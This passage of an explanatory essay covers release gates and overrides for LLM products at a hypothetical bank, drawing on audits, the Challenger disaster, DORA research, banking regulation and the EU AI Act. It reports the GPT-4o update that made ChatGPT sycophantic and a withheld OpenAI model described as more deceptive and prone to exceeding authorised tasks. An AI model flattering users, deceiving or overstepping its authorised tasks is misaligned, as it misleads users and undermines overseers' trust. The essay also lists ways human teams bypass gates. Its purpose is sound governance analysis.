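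The central list of exceptions was a spreadsheet of about ten columns that had no links to supporting documents and left out systems still in development. When the auditors asked the responsible officials to justify recent moderate- and high-risk exceptions, only one could supply cost estimates or technical reasons. Security executives said they were briefed on every exception, but they didn't know why officials had made them or what the alternatives would have cost. On one platform, an official had accepted that 27 security controls were missing, including secure communications and the ability to detect unauthorised changes to software.

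The IRS already had a good template, with space for the weakness, the affected policy, the mitigations considered and a signature at each level of review, but staff used it only in some situations. The agency agreed to collect full justifications and review them twice a year, although the auditors had recommended quarterly reviews.

### Avoiding the gate altogether

Many releases bypass a gate without an override, which leaves no override record. The simplest way is to mark a check as non-blocking. One line in a workflow file can make the server continue after an error, and a failed check blocks a merge only if the repository's rules require that check. GitHub's "Evaluate" mode reports what a ruleset would have blocked, but it blocks nothing until a team switches the ruleset to "Active".

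Changes can also bypass the gate in other ways. Staff may edit a prompt in a database, as in the earlier bank example, or move it to a folder that doesn't trigger the tests. A developer can delete the failing test cases, or describe a change as minor so that it gets lighter checks. A "pilot" that was exempt because it had 50 users may keep its exemption after growing to 50,000. Some of these bypasses are deliberate, but someone who renames folders while tidying them may not know that the gate depends on the names.

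Teams can also leave a check in place and ignore its result. *Continuous Integration Theater* (2019) examined 1,270 open-source projects that used an automated testing service. In 85% of them, at least one broken build stayed broken for more than four days. The study is fairly old and concerns ordinary code. A broken build also doesn't always mean anyone released the broken version.

The bank can detect most of these bypasses with a daily program that lists the digests of all live prompts, models and settings and checks that each has a pass or a valid waiver. Anything without either has avoided the gate. This check won't reveal a lowered threshold or a deleted test case, since the artifact will have passed under the weaker rule, so someone also has to review changes to the rules and the test set.

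Overly broad rules encourage people to avoid them. Until August 2026, a team that wanted to ban a file type from a GitHub repository but needed it in one folder had to relax the rule for everyone or enforce it elsewhere. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes a feature that lets the team exempt only that folder.

### Should a gate allow overrides?

The first reason to allow overrides is that the gate can block urgent repairs. If it wrongly blocks 10% of good candidates, it will eventually block the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. Similarly, the near-unavoidable warfarin alert in the hospital trial delayed drugs that patients needed.

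Under the cost formula from the discussion of thresholds, if an unsafe release costs 50 times as much as a needless block, the bank should block any candidate with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. During an attack, every day of delay harms customers, so a needless block might cost ten times as much as usual. The limit then rises to 10/60, or about 17%. A candidate with a 5% chance of being unsafe should therefore wait in an ordinary week but go out during the attack, and the person who wrote the rule couldn't have known which situation would apply.

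A ban on overrides would also leave the pressure to release in place. A developer with an angry manager and no approved way to bypass the gate may well edit the live prompt by hand, leaving the bank with no gate result and no record of the change.

A real emergency does not always require an override. The bank could turn off document uploads for a day, or roll back if an older version lacks the flaw. It could also keep a ten-minute emergency suite that tests only the vetoes. An emergency override would then skip the slow quality checks but still run the test for leaked account data.

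The main argument against overrides is that they become routine. The classic account of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket joint. The design didn't allow for any damage to the seals, but engineers had found some as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and kept flying. As later flights came back with more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

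Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In 1985 NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the booster joint, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The night before that launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stop the seals from working, but they couldn't prove it with the data they had. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers withdrew the objection.

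Vaughan found that the managers mostly followed the rules. Waivers were an official procedure with forms and reviews, so good paperwork alone won't protect the bank. Standards drifted because managers judged each flight against the previous one, and a non-regression margin without a floor permits the same slow decline. Anyone who renews a waiver should compare the candidate with the original requirement, not with what the bank last accepted.

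A run of harmless overrides is also weak evidence that overriding is safe. If one overridden release in 50 causes serious harm, ten in a row will cause none 82% of the time. Ten releases without serious harm are compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 26%.

Data on how common exceptions are and how long they last is poor. Replica's *Trading Safety for Speed* (2026) surveyed 200 US cybersecurity leaders and reports that all of their organisations had granted security or compliance exceptions in the past year. Of these, 63% used a formal process and 33.5% relied on informal approvals, such as an email, a chat message or a spoken yes. Replica sells the kind of secure workspace the report recommends. The unanimous answer also suggests the question was broad. The survey doesn't give the number of exceptions per company or their age. There seems to be no published count of security exceptions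 still in force after their end date.

The closest substitute for direct evidence on waivers comes from software code. Developers can add a comment that tells a static analysis tool to ignore a warning, which works like a waiver with no end date. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of these suppressions in a project tends to keep growing, and that about half of them had no effect on any warning. Even a useless suppression can do harm by hiding a new warning that later appears in the same place.

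On balance, the bank should allow overrides, because it can review and withdraw a recorded exception but not a hidden one. But it should make each renewal harder than the original request, and a second waiver for the same check should trigger a review of that check.

### The GPT-4o release

A company can also make the opposite mistake and release a candidate that passed its tests even though there are good reasons to doubt it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, and published two accounts of what happened.

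The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. It attributed the problem to training that relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to train the model away from flattery, broaden its evaluations and let more users test models before release. The account didn't mention that anyone had doubts beforehand.

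OpenAI published a second, more detailed and more self-critical account on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to block launches. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

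OpenAI's update did well in both the automated tests and the user trial. Some expert testers had doubts, but they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on sessions, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to release it because the test and trial results were good. Nobody overrode a failed gate, so an audit of overrides would have found nothing wrong.

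OpenAI then said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and planned to offer some models to volunteers first for feedback.

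These changes are sensible, but the warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have vague doubts about half of all updates, blocking on every doubt would stop many good ones. The bank could let any tester hold a passing candidate for two days while a colleague turns the doubt into test cases. If the tester thinks the assistant has become too eager to please, the colleague could write 50 conversations in which a customer proposes a bad financial plan and compare how the two versions respond.

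### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of failed candidates that a team releases anyway. Most platforms make it easy to count overrides. GitHub's dashboard shows which repositories have the most bypasses, and Google Cloud's *View audit logs for Cloud Run events* gives separate searches for blocked deployments, break-glass events and cases where the check failed open.

Google Cloud logs a break-glass event even if the image would have passed, so its count of these events can overstate the number of real overrides. GitHub's bypass count can be too low, because silent exemptions let changes through without recording a bypass.

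A high override rate has two common explanations. The gate may be so inaccurate that people are right to overrule it, or the team may be ignoring good warnings. Research on suppressed code warnings gives some support to each. Hu and colleagues list false positives among the common reasons for suppressing a warning, but *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of 1,425 Java projects, found that false positives accounted for only a small share of suppressions. A company therefore can't assume that its developers override a gate because the gate is wrong.

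Incident rates after release help distinguish a gate that blocks safe releases from a team that ignores valid warnings. Suppose two teams have each overridden 40 failures, and 2% of the releases that pass their gates later cause an incident. One of the first team's overridden releases caused an incident (2.5%), so its overrides look no riskier than its ordinary releases, although with only 40 of them the true rate could be as high as 13%. Ten of the second team's overridden releases caused incidents (25%), which means that team is ignoring a gate that works.

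Even a low incident rate doesn't prove that the first team's gate is bad. Its developers may be good at recognising false blocks, and the candidates they left blocked may have been dangerous. To find out, someone outside the team can read the failed conversations from both released and blocked candidates without knowing which were released. This review also works for harm that is too rare or too slow to appear as an incident, such as bad advice about a pension.

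The bank should also break the override rate down by check. If 35 of the 40 overrides concern one check, fixing that check will do more good than telling developers to request fewer overrides. The bank should investigate a rate near zero too. It may mean that the gate is accurate and people respect it, or that people find it easier to lower the thresholds and edit prompts in the database than to request an override.

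## Who owns the release decision

In the sample waiver, the head of customer service approved the release of an assistant that had failed a check. They may be the wrong person to approve it, because they gain from a quick release, while the compliance department would have to explain a bad answer to the regulator. A release involves several separate powers that different people can hold, although companies often settle such questions by announcing that a team "owns" the release.

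### Five rights

- **Writing the check** means deciding what to test and which answers count as correct.
- **Setting the threshold** means deciding how many failures the company will accept.
- **Running the gate** means operating the pipeline that produces and enforces the verdict.
- **Granting an exception** means releasing a candidate that has failed.
- **Answering for harm** means explaining a bad release to customers, regulators and the board, and bearing the consequences.

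Each right calls for different knowledge. Writing checks for the bank's assistant requires knowing what customers ask and when the rules on investment advice apply. Setting the threshold requires knowing how much harm the bank will tolerate to avoid a delay, which no engineer can work out from the test results. Running the gate requires ordinary engineering knowledge.

A person who holds one of these rights can also use it to override another. Whoever picks the test cases can make any threshold easy to meet, and whoever runs the pipeline can mark a check as non-blocking. A manager who grants every request for an exception has in effect removed the threshold. Conversely, someone who answers for harm but holds none of the other rights can't prevent a bad release and can only take the blame for it.

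### A failed floor the day before launch

Suppose a supermarket chain has hired the bank to run an assistant for holders of the supermarket's credit card. The contract sets the launch for Tuesday, and the bank must pay £50,000 for each day of delay. On Monday morning the candidate model passes 186 of 200 tests on regulated advice, or 93%, which is below the required 95%. In each of the 14 tests it failed, it recommended a particular financial product.

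A candidate with a true pass rate of exactly 95% would fail 14 or more of 200 cases about 13% of the time, so the product team can plausibly call the result bad luck, but it can't prove that by Tuesday. The supermarket's customers also have no earlier version to fall back on.

The table shows who holds each right under three common arrangements.

| Right | Product team owns everything | Central platform sets defaults | Independent risk function approves |
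|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the check | Product team | Platform team, with additions from the product team | Product team, with review by the risk function |
| Setting the threshold | Product team | Platform team | Risk function |
| Running the gate | Product team | Platform team | Platform team |
| Granting an exception | Head of product | Often nobody in particular | Risk function |
| Answering for harm | Head of product | Head of product | Head of product, and the risk function for what it approved |

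If the product team owns everything, the people who understand the assistant best can start reading the failed conversations at once. They may find that one ambiguous line in the prompt caused most of the failures, fix it and rerun the tests by the evening. But if the fix doesn't work, the same people can also lower the floor to 93% or decide that four of the replies were acceptable, which would bring the score to exactly 95%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because borderline replies look more acceptable when each day of delay costs £50,000. The log will then show a pass, and nobody outside the team will know there was a decision to review.

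With a central platform, the product team can't edit the floor, so the log records the failure. The platform engineers know the pipeline well but may not know whether a reply counts as regulated advice. Their default may also suit this product badly. Meta found that teams rarely change defaults, so this product could easily have ended up with a 95% floor chosen for assistants that never discuss money. Exceptions are a larger problem, because a platform engineer has no authority to accept a regulatory risk for the bank. A request for an exception therefore goes up the hierarchy until it reaches an executive who will decide, perhaps without reading any of the conversations.

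An independent risk officer doesn't lose a bonus if the launch slips and can consider options between full approval and refusal. For example, the assistant could launch on Tuesday handling only balances and lost cards, and pass every question about products to staff. That might satisfy most of the contract if the restricted version passes its own tests. The risk officer has a bias too, because the bank is more likely to blame the officer for a harmful release than for a late one. The officer also has to understand 14 conversations in an afternoon, and a risk team that first sees the assistant on Monday will probably just refuse.

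Whoever signed a contract with a fixed date and no conditions made part of the release decision long before Monday. The bank could have made the date conditional on passing the safety gates, or agreed in advance which functions it could leave out. It could also have run the full gate two weeks earlier, which would have left time to fix a failure.

### Keeping the tests away from the developers

The usual argument for separating test owners from developers concerns motives, but there is also a statistical reason. In the design of ease.ml/ci, Renggli and colleagues distinguish an integration team, which supplies the test set and sets the required reliability, from a development team, which submits models. They separate the two mainly because each verdict that developers see makes the test set less reliable. They note that one group can play both roles in practice.

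Developers who wrote the test cases know far more about them than they could learn from a pass-fail verdict. They can tune a prompt to every case before they submit anything, so testing on the number of cases the system calculates no longer provides the promised guarantee.

When the system hides its verdicts from developers, it accepts every submission and emails the result to someone else. That person therefore needs the authority to stop the release.

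Renggli and colleagues report that even experienced engineers at large technology companies who used their system could be "clueless" about building a test set for a given level of reliability. A product team is more likely to know what its assistant gets wrong than how many test cases it needs to show the fault is fixed. A central team can help with the statistics without having to understand every product.

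Test owners who don't work on the product will sometimes mark a correct answer as wrong, and they will miss weaknesses that any of its developers could have named. To reduce these errors, the bank can let developers propose cases and dispute labels while somebody else makes the final choice and keeps part of the release set hidden. Developers also need their own practice set, or they will use the first release test to find faults they could have found earlier.

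### What approval boards do to delivery

Separate approvers also take time. Many companies require approval for each change from a senior manager or a change advisory board, which is a committee outside the team. Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme surveys people who work in software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that such approvals harm delivery performance, and that the research found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams release changes in larger batches, which are riskier.

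These results come from the survey behind DORA's *Accelerate* (2019). A 2018 book of the same name drew on the 2014 to 2017 surveys. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's finding that teams with outside approval delivered less often and recovered more slowly from failures, and that outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. The book concluded that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failed changes.

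The book's conclusion goes further than its data. The surveys are self-reported, and the causation behind a correlation in such data can run either way. A company with fragile systems may deliver slowly, suffer a bad outage and set up a board in response. DORA itself lists adding approvals after stability problems as a common mistake, so this does happen. The failure measure is also too narrow for a safety gate. It captures changes that break a service, so it would miss an assistant that runs without a fault for months while giving bad pension advice.

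The evidence on approvals is also getting old. DORA's guidance still rests on the 2019 survey. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, focused on how developers use AI and linked that use to faster delivery but less stable software. If AI helps the bank produce three times as many candidates, a committee that reads each one will become an even worse bottleneck.

Boards also seldom reject changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they saw, according to a summary on sysdesign-wiki. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may withdraw weak changes before the meeting, but if a board has never rejected a change, its record is no evidence that it would.

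DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is developing it, with automated tests to catch problems early. This meets the usual rule on separation of duties, under which no one may approve their own change. Peer review protects against one developer's mistake or fraud, but it protects less against deadline pressure, because the developer and the reviewer both want to release on time.

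DORA leaves one kind of decision to senior people, the trade-off between speed to market and business risk. A model that fails a safety floor the day before launch is a clear example. The findings are therefore evidence against having outsiders approve every release, but outsiders can still set the rules in advance and decide the exceptions. If the bank tests 50 candidates a year and the gate blocks five, the risk function reads at most five cases instead of 50.

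That suggests the following division for the bank. The product team and compliance staff write the checks together. The risk function sets the safety floors, and the product team sets the floors for matters such as tone. The platform team runs the gate but can't change any of the floors. Only a named risk officer, or a deputy on weekends, can grant an exception to a safety floor, and they promise to answer requests within a few hours. The head of customer service is accountable for harm and can stop any release, even one that has passed the gate, but can't approve one that has failed.

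DORA also found that teams perform better when they understand how to get a change approved. The bank should therefore publish the officer's name and the evidence required for an exception before anyone urgently needs one.

### Model validation in banks

US bank regulators have worked on this problem since well before LLMs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and guidance on validating models in 2000. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, shaped the field. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will repay.

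"Effective challenge" means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need a reason to be critical, which is stronger when they work separately from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approval. They also need the technical skill to find faults and enough standing for managers to act on what they find.

Under the 2011 guidance, models were generally to be validated by people who neither developed nor used them and had no stake in the result. The regulators preferred to judge independence by what the validators did, and didn't treat an organisation chart as proof of it. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically and added tests. The regulators were wary of relying on users to challenge a model, because users rarely dispute a result that favours them. The same objection applies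 to the head of customer service in the sample waiver.

When validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or allow it only "under very tight constraints" until someone fixed them. If they were too severe for that, it was to reject the model. For the supermarket launch, this would rule out the full assistant on Tuesday but might permit the version that handles only balances and lost cards.

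The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for challengers with expertise, independence and standing. But it puts less weight on structure, and the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is rather than how the bank organises its risk function.

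The regulators also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on its use. This passage gives a product team little support for launching the supermarket candidate, because it deals with a model that the bank hasn't finished testing, and the candidate has been tested and has failed.

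The new guidance is also softer because regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. If the bank in the running example were American, its customer assistant would fall outside the guidance. The fraud screener is harder to place, because it is a language model that only labels messages, and the regulators don't define generative AI. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort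 out many such concerns themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

The OCC (2026) closed part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure and how much a system can do on its own, rather than how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

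According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the measures a bank may put in place include accountable executives, a named owner for each use, and authority to approve a system at important stages of its life. The summary says the framework creates no new requirements for banks. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

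An American bank can therefore expect an examiner to ask who approved its assistant, but none of these documents requires the approver to be independent. The 2011 definition of effective challenge is still the clearest standard the bank could adopt voluntarily.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

If the bank has customers in the EU, it also has to consider the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Act assigns duties to companies rather than to teams within them. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The bank would be both provider and deployer of its own assistant, even though it rents the underlying model. If the supermarket offers the assistant under its own brand, it might become the provider, so the contract should settle that question along with the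 launch date.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act exempts fraud detection from that category. The fraud screener would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would the assistant unless the bank began using it to decide who gets a loan.

A provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance, which is close to a legal description of a gate. It must also manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. Its quality management system must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep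 its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use.

The Act requires a provider to set a threshold before testing and to assign responsibility in writing, but it doesn't stop the provider from giving all five rights to one team. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring.

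The duties start at different times. Rules for suppliers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which does cover the bank's assistant, was set to start on 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The bank's lawyers should check the timetable now in force, because many published summaries still give the original dates.

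### How many companies let the gate decide alone

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies repeatedly in 2026 about releasing agents on automated test results alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported in August that 56% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents either allowed some changes into production without human review or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

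Of the August respondents whose companies test before release, 61% said that in the previous 12 months at least one agent or LLM feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers.

The surveys before and after these two had different groups of respondents, and the October survey also used different wording. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* gives the size of the June sample, and Machine Learning Times reproduces the June findings on failures. The July failure figure is from VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, and the October figures are from Kota's *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (2026).

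| Survey | Release without human review | Failure after passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| June | 66% of 157 respondents allow it or are building towards it | Half had one that reached a customer |
| July | 75% of those deploying agents allow it or are building towards it | Just under half had one that reached a customer |
| August | 56% of those deploying agents allow it or are building towards it | 61% of those who test had one that reached a customer |
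| October | 24% allow it now | 42% of those who test had one, and about half of these reached customers |

The October figure of 24% leaves out companies still building towards unreviewed release, so it does not show a fall from 56%. The closest August figure is the 27% of all respondents who already let some low-risk agents deploy changes on their own. The June and July figures may not be comparable either, because the 66% appears to include companies that deploy no agents.

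Even the comparison between July and August is shaky. All the respondents chose to take part, and each survey drew a separate group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Only about 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at companies that deploy agents, so sampling error alone gives the 56% a margin of about nine points either way. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. A change in respondents' job titles is therefore less likely to explain the drop, but the July and August groups could still differ in other ways.

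The failure figures suggest that the mix of respondents changed between the July and August surveys. The question covers the previous 12 months, so both sets of answers describe nearly the same period, and the share of companies with a failure could hardly have risen from under half to 61% in a month otherwise. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, which is implausibly fast for large companies. If a change in respondents can move those figures by more than ten points, it could also account for much of the fall in unreviewed release. Kota, writing for VentureBeat in November, puts the share with a failure at roughly 42% to 52% across the surveys, a range that doesn't include August's 61%.

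These figures also don't measure how often a pass is wrong. A company with one failure in hundreds of releases counts the same as a company with two failures in two releases. If 1% of passing releases later failed, 61% of companies with 94 releases a year would have at least one failure.

In July, VentureBeat found that companies whose tests had missed a failure were the most likely to be taking people out of the release decision. These companies may release more agents, which would give them both more failures and more reason to automate. In October, companies that allowed unreviewed changes also reported far more missed failures. This could be because reviewers catch mistakes or because these companies make more changes, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

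### Meta removes reviewers and OpenAI adds them

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) described internal documents on Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, a product team generally needed approval from risk reviewers before it could release a change. Under the plan, the team fills in a questionnaire about the project and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

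The principle is sound and matches DORA's advice against treating all changes alike, but the plan's weak point is its evidence. Meta's Service Health Checker measures what a change does to live machines, whereas a questionnaire records what the product team believes about its own product. A team that hasn't noticed a risk won't report it, and a team in a hurry can describe a change as minor. The plan therefore gives much of the control over the verdict back to the people who want to launch. If the bank used a similar form to sort releases by risk, it could limit this problem by having the pipeline check the answers it can verify, such as whether the assistant has gained access to a payment tool. Someone outside the team could also review a random sample of releases the form classed as low-risk.

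*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes reviews that OpenAI has added before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, and its reviewer can ask why a test is missing, which an automated gate can't do.

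OpenAI has also held back a major product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

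The comparison with the GPT-4o release is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, while the GPT-4o update had passed them. OpenAI's reviewers also work for OpenAI, and one blocked release doesn't show how many doubtful ones they have approved. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The bank couldn't prepare a full safety case for every prompt change, but it could ask for one when the assistant first gains the ability to move money and let the automated gate check changes to how refusals are worded.
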